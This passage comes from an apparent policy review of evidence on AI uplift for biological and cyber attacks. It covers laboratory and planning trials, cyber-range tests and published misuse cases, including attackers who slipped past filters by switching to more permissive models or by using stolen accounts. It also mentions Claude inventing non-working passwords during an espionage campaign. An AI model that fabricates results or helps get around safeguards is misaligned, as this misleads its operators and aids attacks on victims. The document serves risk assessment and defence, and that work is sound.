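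The Active Site result changed forecasts slightly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems about right for a trial that found no large effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Why AI did not help more

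In the trial, 55% of the internet group grew cells without a mentor, far more than Active Site had expected. Growing cells depends on cleanliness and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills that biologists usually learn from a mentor. The result supports the claim by Jia, Bostock and Mak that beginners can learn basic laboratory techniques quickly.

Participants had more trouble assembling DNA, a task done partly on a computer. They had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most failures appeared to happen at the bench.

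Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded (41%), which is about twice the 21% success rate (12 of 56) implied by the original records.

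The models often gave wrong advice about this choice. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 17 failed, so better advice would not have removed the need for practical skill.

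Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Newer models also give better answers to badly written questions. These improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but the analysis did not measure uplift, because no novice used the newer models' advice at the bench.

Participants might also have used AI badly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an experiment might have helped a model identify what went wrong. People who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but the evidence is weak because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a benefit of using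 AI.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show careful technique, which is hard to learn from text. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Perhaps the AI users learned enough biology to notice bad advice.

Refusals probably explain very little of the result, because the tasks were harmless and Active Site had switched off the models' safety classifiers. Someone using an ordinary public model for an attack might get less help than the novices in the trial did. Refusals did hamper some participants in RAND's 2024 study, which used public versions of the models.

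Developers differ widely in how often their models refuse high-risk requests. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of them in a test of its safeguards, while the best models on the same test refuse over 90%. A trial with safeguards off is better for judging whether a model needs them, while one with safeguards on is better for judging whether the public is safe after release.

### What AI adds for trained biologists

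If experts gain more from AI than novices do, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects, trials with novices may miss much of the danger. Most studies of experts have tested planning, which is quicker and safer than laboratory work. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates planned how to reconstruct a virus and scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with only the internet. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, average scores were significantly higher with AI (0.64) than without it (0.37), but even the best plans were not fully workable.

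Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 describes a more ambitious exercise, in which Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a specialist in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two of the world's leading experts on the disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

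Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considers this its strongest sign that the model can substitute for rare expertise.

The sample is still very small. If the generalists and specialists were equally good, two generalist pairs would take the top two places by luck one time in five. The exercise also had no group without AI, so the specialists' normal advantage on this problem is unknown, and the graders guessed the time saved. But it is a striking example of people working well outside their own field, which some of Righetti's interviewees had considered difficult even for biologists with doctorates.

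In another exercise, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquiring and producing the agent. Experts found a critical gap in every plan. These results fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that production is harder than design, though the teams never had to produce anything.

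The weaknesses Anthropic's reviewers found also suggest that experts gain more than novices. Mythos 5 occasionally made errors that would have ruined the work if uncaught, and its first plans were too optimistic. It sometimes identified a flaw in a request but carried on anyway. Its laboratory instructions were superficial until an expert improved them.

SecureBio's own scientists reached a similar view of GPT-5.6 Sol after working with a version that had no safeguards. They found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed a person's judgement. They were describing their own experience and had no control group, so their account can suggest how the model helps but not how much.

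None of the planning exercises tested whether a design would work. Anthropic acknowledges this as a major limitation and adds that AI generally performs worse in real work than in well-defined tests. Anthropic's best results also came from people who were expert in both the science and the use of language models, and few potential attackers are expert in either.

### Whether to test novices or experts

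Righetti, who helped run the trial, described its lessons in a piece published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, including teams working on new designs, but expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research itself could be dangerous.

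Both novices and experts are worth studying, because a small effect on novices can matter more than a large one on experts. By Righetti's population figures, raising the share of biologists who can make a virus from 20% to 40% would add 30,000 capable people, while raising the share of STEM graduates who can do so from 1% to 2% would add 200,000.

The small effect is much harder to detect. A conventional trial with 80% power would need about 80 people per group to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, but about 2,300 per group to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. No one is likely to put 4,600 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. A trial of novices that finds no effect on the final outcome therefore gives little reassurance about small changes, and researchers will have to rely on partial progress or easier tasks.

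People with some training, such as recent biology graduates, may be the most useful group to test. Enough of them would succeed for a trial of ordinary size to be informative, and they far outnumber specialists. They can also recognise some bad advice. Active Site found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI, but all of them were near-beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about people experienced in laboratory work.

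AI made novices several times as accurate on planning tasks at a computer but barely helped them in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work. That explanation may be incomplete, because the notebooks from the Active Site trial show that much of the failure in assembling DNA came from bad advice on a digital step. Mid-2025 models were worse at some digital tasks than their test scores implied.

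If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, uplift in the laboratory could rise quickly as models improve, though the forecasters did not expect it to. After seeing the Active Site results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the three tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. Those forecasts could be wrong in either direction. They were made before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, and forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models improve on tests, but this group also expected AI to help more in 2025 than it did.

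A new laboratory trial would be the best way to find out whether AI gives people laboratory biology skills. In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection was in the early stages of running one. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial, with no laboratory work, that compared novices using its Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, another company's model. Reflection wanted to know how much danger releasing Beam would add to what was already available, but the trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

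Time is a bigger obstacle to better evidence than money. A team of four worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, and developers released four leading models while the participants were in the laboratory. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions.

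Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can repeat for every model. If a trial shows that a released model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards. He wants companies to have the tighter safeguards ready in advance, because good ones take months to build. The plan requires developers to be able to change a model's safeguards after release, which they cannot do once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

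## Tests of whether AI can replace hacking skill

Tests of hacking are much quicker to repeat than trials in biology, because a model with a network connection and the right tools can attack a computer by itself. Testers can give it a target and see how far it gets. Active Site's biology trial needed 153 people and eight weeks of laboratory time because a language model cannot grow cells on its own. Models have improved so fast that some of the hacking tests are now too easy.

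### Single challenges and simulated networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which people also use for practice and in competitions. Each challenge hides a piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness that the player has to find and exploit. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, grades its challenges by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels, from challenges for someone technical who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, to challenges for people with at least ten years in the field.

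No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Single challenges leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. The player knows that a weakness exists, and the flag proves that the attack worked. On a company's network, an attacker has to decide which machines are worth the effort and use each foothold to reach the next. Small chances of failure also add up. If an attack takes 32 steps and allows no retries, someone with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish about 3% of the time. With a 99% chance at each step, they would finish about 72% of the time.

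AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must chain many steps. The Last Ones has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

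These two ranges are still easier than most real targets. Their designers planted the weaknesses, and the model starts with access to the network. Nobody is watching for intruders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

Models improved steadily on The Last Ones before any of them finished it. With a fixed budget of ten million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. AISI also found that raising the token budget tenfold increased progress by up to 59%, and that users needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

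In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the range's design went through a security review, as the design of a careful company's network would. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models took over the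 network in every completed run.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
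| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that runs with GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

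AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with attacks, so the public could not expect the same results. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The extra access probably did not decide the outcome, since GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's comparison model, failed every time.

The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. Even the quickest run lasted more than five hours, which might have given an alert security team time to notice the intruder and cut it off. The 23 successes were also all on a single network. The models can beat that network reliably, but another company's network might have fewer or different weaknesses.

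Tests on real products suggest that AI models' hacking skill still has limits. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, sets them tasks on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for a model.

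AISI has also had trouble estimating how fast these abilities grow. It measures the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The first rate would multiply the length by 2.8 in a year, and the second by almost six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI adds that its results understate what the newest models can do, because it limits every task to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time.

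### What the skill costs to rent

The biology trials mainly tested how much a novice could learn to do with AI. In the network tests, the model does the work, so the user may not need to learn anything. The important questions then are how much the skill costs to rent and whether anyone will refuse to supply it. LockBit's affiliates could rent ransomware but still had to break into the victim's network themselves, and a model could now do that for them.

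The skill is cheap at $168 a run. A professional who charged $100 an hour would have to take over Zero Energy within about 1 hour 41 minutes to match that price. The quickest run cost less than $10 an hour, which is below Britain's minimum wage.

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems with permission and report the weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid 40 penetration testers in China about $150 each to take part in an experiment with eight hours of testing. The median Astra run cost only slightly more than that. But the $150 was a reward for joining a study, and commercial rates may be much higher, in which case the Astra run would be cheaper than hiring a tester for a day.

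Older and open-weight models are cheaper still. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models. But on average none of them got close to finishing, so the price of a run can understate the cost of a success. If a $1.19 run worked once in 100 tries, each success would cost $119, less than a median run with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the model could not do one of the necessary steps, more runs would not help. On a real network, the 99 failures might also alert the victim.

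Refusing requests and banning customers work only for models that people cannot download. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026, so if that gap held, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. If they do, restricting the closed models would delay attackers by only a few months.

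### Trials of people with and without AI

Few studies have compared novice hackers with and without AI. The largest is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 lower-skilled participants attempted security challenges, half of them with AI tools. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

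The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants generally struggled even with AI, and that almost nobody solved the harder challenges. Like the Active Site trial, the study could show very little about the hardest tasks because so few people succeeded at them.

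The result was soon out of date. Sperisen and colleagues later compared AI agents with people and concluded that by April 2026 AI had made offensive hacking much more widely available, even to users without special expertise. Their comparison shows what agents can do, not how well novices direct them. But novices who leave the whole job to an agent have fewer chances to make mistakes than those who must understand and act on a chatbot's advice.

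The best evidence about experienced people comes from Yu and colleagues. They paired 40 penetration testers with similar backgrounds and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent running an inexpensive DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network, and experts scored the weaknesses they found by severity.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 |
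| Average weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Testers who found weaknesses in internal systems | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Testers who strayed outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, a large effect for such a small study. Expertise still mattered, since the highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent once with no human help. It scored 76, more than the average tester who used it, but never got into the internal network. It kept working on one system that led no further, whereas one tester noticed a similar dead end and told the agent to try elsewhere. In this study, people mostly contributed judgement about where to go next. The Astra models needed no such guidance on Zero Energy, so better models may need less of it.

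Less rigorous evidence also suggests that skilled people gain more from AI. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. In *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, Mitchell (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Hack The Box did not assign the AI at random, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways.

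Other studies of beginners provide even less evidence about uplift. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed a single student with no hacking experience. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) observed 41 people using an AI assistant in a live contest, but had no comparison group working without one.

Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill or Shortcut?*, a study of six years of student competitions run by Carnegie Mellon University, that students can now get the right answer without learning how to find it. In 2026, the median time to the first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes. The competition records cannot prove that AI caused the change, but they illustrate why a test of what novices have learned could miss a large rise in what they can do.

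### Finding flaws in order to fix them

A company can use the same ability to test its own systems. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, a company could test a network like Zero Energy every week for about $8,700 a year.

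If more spending keeps revealing more flaws, defenders and attackers are competing to outspend each other. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's argument that making a system secure requires spending more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Defenders have some advantages, since they can give the model their source code and network plans and search without interruption. But an attacker can try 100 companies for $16,800 and needs only one of them to be careless.

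Defenders also have more work to do than attackers once they find a possible weakness. In the study by Yu and colleagues, testers with AI submitted 411 possible weaknesses, compared with 139 from testers without it, and the experts who checked them rejected about a quarter. Defenders then have to repair the real ones without disrupting the business. They could also face legal trouble if an AI agent strays outside its permitted targets, which would matter little to a criminal.

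Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders for now, so attacks will probably increase. In September, software makers were reported to have issued patches at record rates over the summer, with no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The record patching shows that defenders made some use of the time before attacks rose, but they may have had only a few months.

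Anthropic gave some defenders a head start by letting selected companies and government agencies use Mythos Preview early. But someone has to choose who gets access. A small hospital or unpaid programmer left off the list can't use the model to check their own systems and has to wait for others to find and fix flaws in the software they share.

### Whether biology will give as much warning

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (August 2026) argued that governments had clearer warning of dangerous hacking abilities than they will have in biology. Security experts had watched models pass recognised milestones for years. A model that finds a flaw and writes a working attack has done much of what a real attacker would do, so the danger is fairly easy to see. In biology, someone still has to get materials and make an experiment work, so SecureBio expects danger to grow gradually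 as models give people more help, with no single clear threshold.

The two RAND studies support this argument. The hacking trial found no significant benefit to novices from using the models, but tests of the models working alone soon showed that the trial was a poor guide to the danger. Biology has no equally direct test, because even if a model can instruct a laboratory robot, someone has to supply and supervise the robot. Governments will therefore have to rely more on trials with people in biology, and these are slow enough that the models tested may be obsolete by the time the results are out.

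SecureBio probably makes the warnings about hacking sound clearer than they were, though. AISI twice underestimated how fast models were improving, and GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to solve it. People still disagreed about Mythos Preview after its release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) set out the public evidence in June because sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated.

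The warnings also did not lead to an orderly response. When Anthropic released Fable, a related model with safeguards, officials feared that users would get around the safeguards. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions. SecureBio wants three things in place before an emergency: access to models for independent testers, standard biological tests, and checks on users who want the most advanced biological capabilities.

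Standard tests, such as the ones SecureBio combines into an index, would make models easier to compare, but the Active Site trial showed that a model can score highly without helping novices much in a laboratory. Regulators who wait for a biological result as clear as the one on Zero Energy may not get it until someone has made a weapon.

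## Misuse seen in AI systems people already use

Tests show what a model could do for an attacker, but not whether attackers use it or how much harm they do with it. Companies that run the models have some evidence about this because they can examine their customers' requests. Anthropic has published several detailed accounts of people misusing its Claude models.

### Three hacking cases from 2025

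Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands on a computer, to steal data and extort money. The campaign may have hit 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded between $75,000 and more than $500,000 from each victim. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take and worked out how much to demand. The criminal evidently knew something about hacking, because they gave the model written instructions on their preferred methods. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

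The same report describes someone in Britain who sold ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic identified no victims, but concluded that the seller could not have written the encryption, or fixed the program when it failed, without Claude. LockBit's affiliates had needed a skilled developer to write the program they rented, while here the developer seems to have been a novice too. This is the clearest of the 2025 cases of AI replacing skill, though Anthropic inferred the seller's ability from their requests, and people also ask for help with things they can do themselves.

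The third attacker was a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes.

If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff can in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, and the operators had to check its output. The group was already skilled and well funded and mostly used publicly available hacking tools, so AI saved it labour more than it added to its expertise.

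### Bigger campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Four of the hacking cases stand out:

| Who acted | Skill | What AI did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking political activist | Unclear, but worked alone | Helped exploit a previously unknown flaw and build a database of stolen records | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
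| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data theft group | Practised criminals, often unfamiliar with the systems they entered | Nearly all the work in one of the thefts | Stole data on about 200 customers of one software company |
| Spies whom Anthropic links to the Russian state | High | Rebuilt malicious programs when security products detected them | Targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 identity records from one |
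| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Trained; one student had interned at a security company | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock | Targeted about 50 organisations and stole student and citizen records |

Of the attackers who acted alone, the activist did the most harm. The activist took about 140,000 records from a single campaign management platform, including some that listed people's political opinions, and then set up a site where visitors could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

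Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is a judgement, because nobody ran the same campaigns without AI for comparison. ShinyHunters was also already known for large thefts, and people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. But 14 break-ins by one person are much stronger evidence than a ransomware advertisement, because the attacks worked.

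Anthropic found no hacking that used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The models' safeguards may have kept attackers away, or attackers may not have needed such capable models. Either way, a threshold that covers only the most capable models would have missed all of these campaigns.

The activist ran the campaign for a month on access stolen from Anthropic's customers. This is a problem for tiered access, because checking who opened an account does not stop a thief from using it.

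### Skill and danger in 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the users (560) had asked for help writing malicious software. Only 54 had used Claude to move through a network after breaking in, and their average risk score was 56 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole sample. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

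The users' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of their risk score, so differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the differences in those parts. This suggests that expertise may matter much less once people have a capable model to work with.

Skill may matter more than these results suggest. Claude graded each user's skill from their requests and use of tools, and a novice with good tools may look like an expert. The study also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. If this tended to exclude unskilled users who achieved nothing, the link between skill and danger would look weaker than it is. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

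### A steady share of a growing total

Data on software flaws and their exploitation cover all software, whether or not attackers use AI and whichever model they use. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another count found 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has stayed steady.

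If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total does. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 670 of the 2025 flaws and 1,400 of the 2026 ones. Defenders would have twice as many urgent repairs to make, and would have to find them among twice as many flaws that nobody is exploiting.

Exploitation appears to have grown more slowly than discovery, at least until June, and the detailed counts do not show it doubling. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of flaws published rose 45%. The share of published flaws that were exploited had fallen to 1.4% from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, attackers would have had to start exploiting about 200 flaws a month after June, up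 from about 80.

Google's analysts counted far fewer exploited flaws but found a faster rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they counted 141 from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two thirds.

The share of recorded flaws that are exploited may be misleading. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, keeps the two counts separate because more organisations can now add flaws to the official catalogue. If they add minor flaws that previously went unrecorded, the exploited share falls even though the danger has not decreased.

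Exploitation also takes time, so the counts for recent flaws will grow. In the first half of 2026, the median gap between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Some attackers are much faster. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that in November, attackers began exploiting five flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, within 24 hours of the flaws entering the catalogue. VulnCheck saw the attacks on decoy computers it had set up, so they show what hackers were trying to do rather than harm to patients. It is not known whether the hackers used AI.

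Security flaws that people use AI to find do not seem unusually dangerous. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify, or 1.3%. He concludes that AI's effect so far has been "real but modest".

Robin Hanson asked for a data series showing that the damage small groups can do grows over time. These counts of flaws are a start, but they don't measure damage, and the Windows flaw behind WannaCry did more harm than hundreds of others.

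### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software as part of Project Glasswing, a defensive programme. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that seven months into the programme, the ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts total findings at 37,966, which would mean fewer than 1% had been fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

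That percentage makes the repair effort look worse than it is, because Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public and about 1,650 were duplicates. At the end of November, Anthropic reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Most of the flaws were still open on either count.

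Many of the reports are also wrong. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. AI has made it much easier to find flaws but not to deal with them.

Slow repairs reduce the value of giving defenders early access to a hacking model. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027. The deadline may push companies to fix flaws faster, but if an overworked volunteer maintainer misses it, attackers could learn about a flaw that still has no fix.

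### Biologists who hid their countries

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic also described five cases in which people in countries where it does not offer its models hid their location while using Claude for research on pathogens or toxins. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check its descriptions.

In the first case, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project, planned for a military research institute, aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the platform's operator returned within days and later began sending biology requests to other, more permissive models. Claude still helped edit write-ups of the research.

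Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Filters kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave only limited, mostly clerical help.

In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on relatives of smallpox in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project involved weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two researchers were studying or redesigning venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. One asked Claude to describe some substances vaguely in progress reports.

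Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* calls the cases "potential plots", which goes further than Anthropic's report. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

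The five cases involved people who already had scientific training, so they provide almost no evidence about novices. They do show a weakness in safeguards designed to stop novices. Anthropic had built its filters mainly to keep untrained people from making known weapons, and the toxin researchers, who were experts working on new compounds, went ahead largely unimpeded.

### An attempt is not a capability

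In the five biology cases, scientists wanted AI's help enough to hide where they were, but none of the cases shows that AI enabled someone to make a dangerous organism they could not have made otherwise. Showing this would take stronger evidence, such as a working result and some reason to think that the person could not have produced it alone.

The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's filters blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

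Legitimate science provides better evidence of what AI can do in biology. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published in the security magazine *War on the Rocks*, bioengineering researcher Kaelber (2026) points out that scientists have already grown viruses designed by AI. He says that for one kind of protein design, the share of designs that work rose from about one in 1,000 in 2022 to half in 2025, so a small team can now make progress that was once out of reach. He thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but that they still cannot make them without specialised supplies. If he is right, AI can already do more in biology than the known misuse shows.

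### What developers cannot see

Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. When the biology platform sent requests to other models, Anthropic could no longer tell whether they succeeded. Alongside Claude, one Chinese defence researcher ran a second model on a private network, where no AI company could monitor it. AI companies also cannot monitor people who run open-weight models on their own computers. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that safeguards are working or that attackers have moved to models nobody monitors.

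The detected cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic chose the most notable ones for its reports, which makes misuse look more successful than it usually is. But Anthropic also says that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be less sophisticated, so it probably misses some of the most capable attackers. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not of how common they are.

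Researchers cannot measure uplift from observed cases of misuse, because there is no comparison group. An experienced criminal might have robbed the same company without AI, but more slowly.

The absence of any AI-assisted epidemic so far is only weak evidence that AI gives little help with biological attacks. Righetti's inputs imply a 99.5% chance of three years without a deliberate epidemic if AI gives little help, and a 96.7% chance if it gives a lot. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should, after three years without a deliberate epidemic, still give the more dangerous one a probability of 49%.

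## The thresholds now set for AI

Safeguards on an AI model cost money and hinder honest users, so someone has to decide which models need them. AI companies mostly decide by testing what a model can do, while the laws now in force mostly set a threshold on a proxy, the computing power used to train the model.

### The levels companies set for themselves

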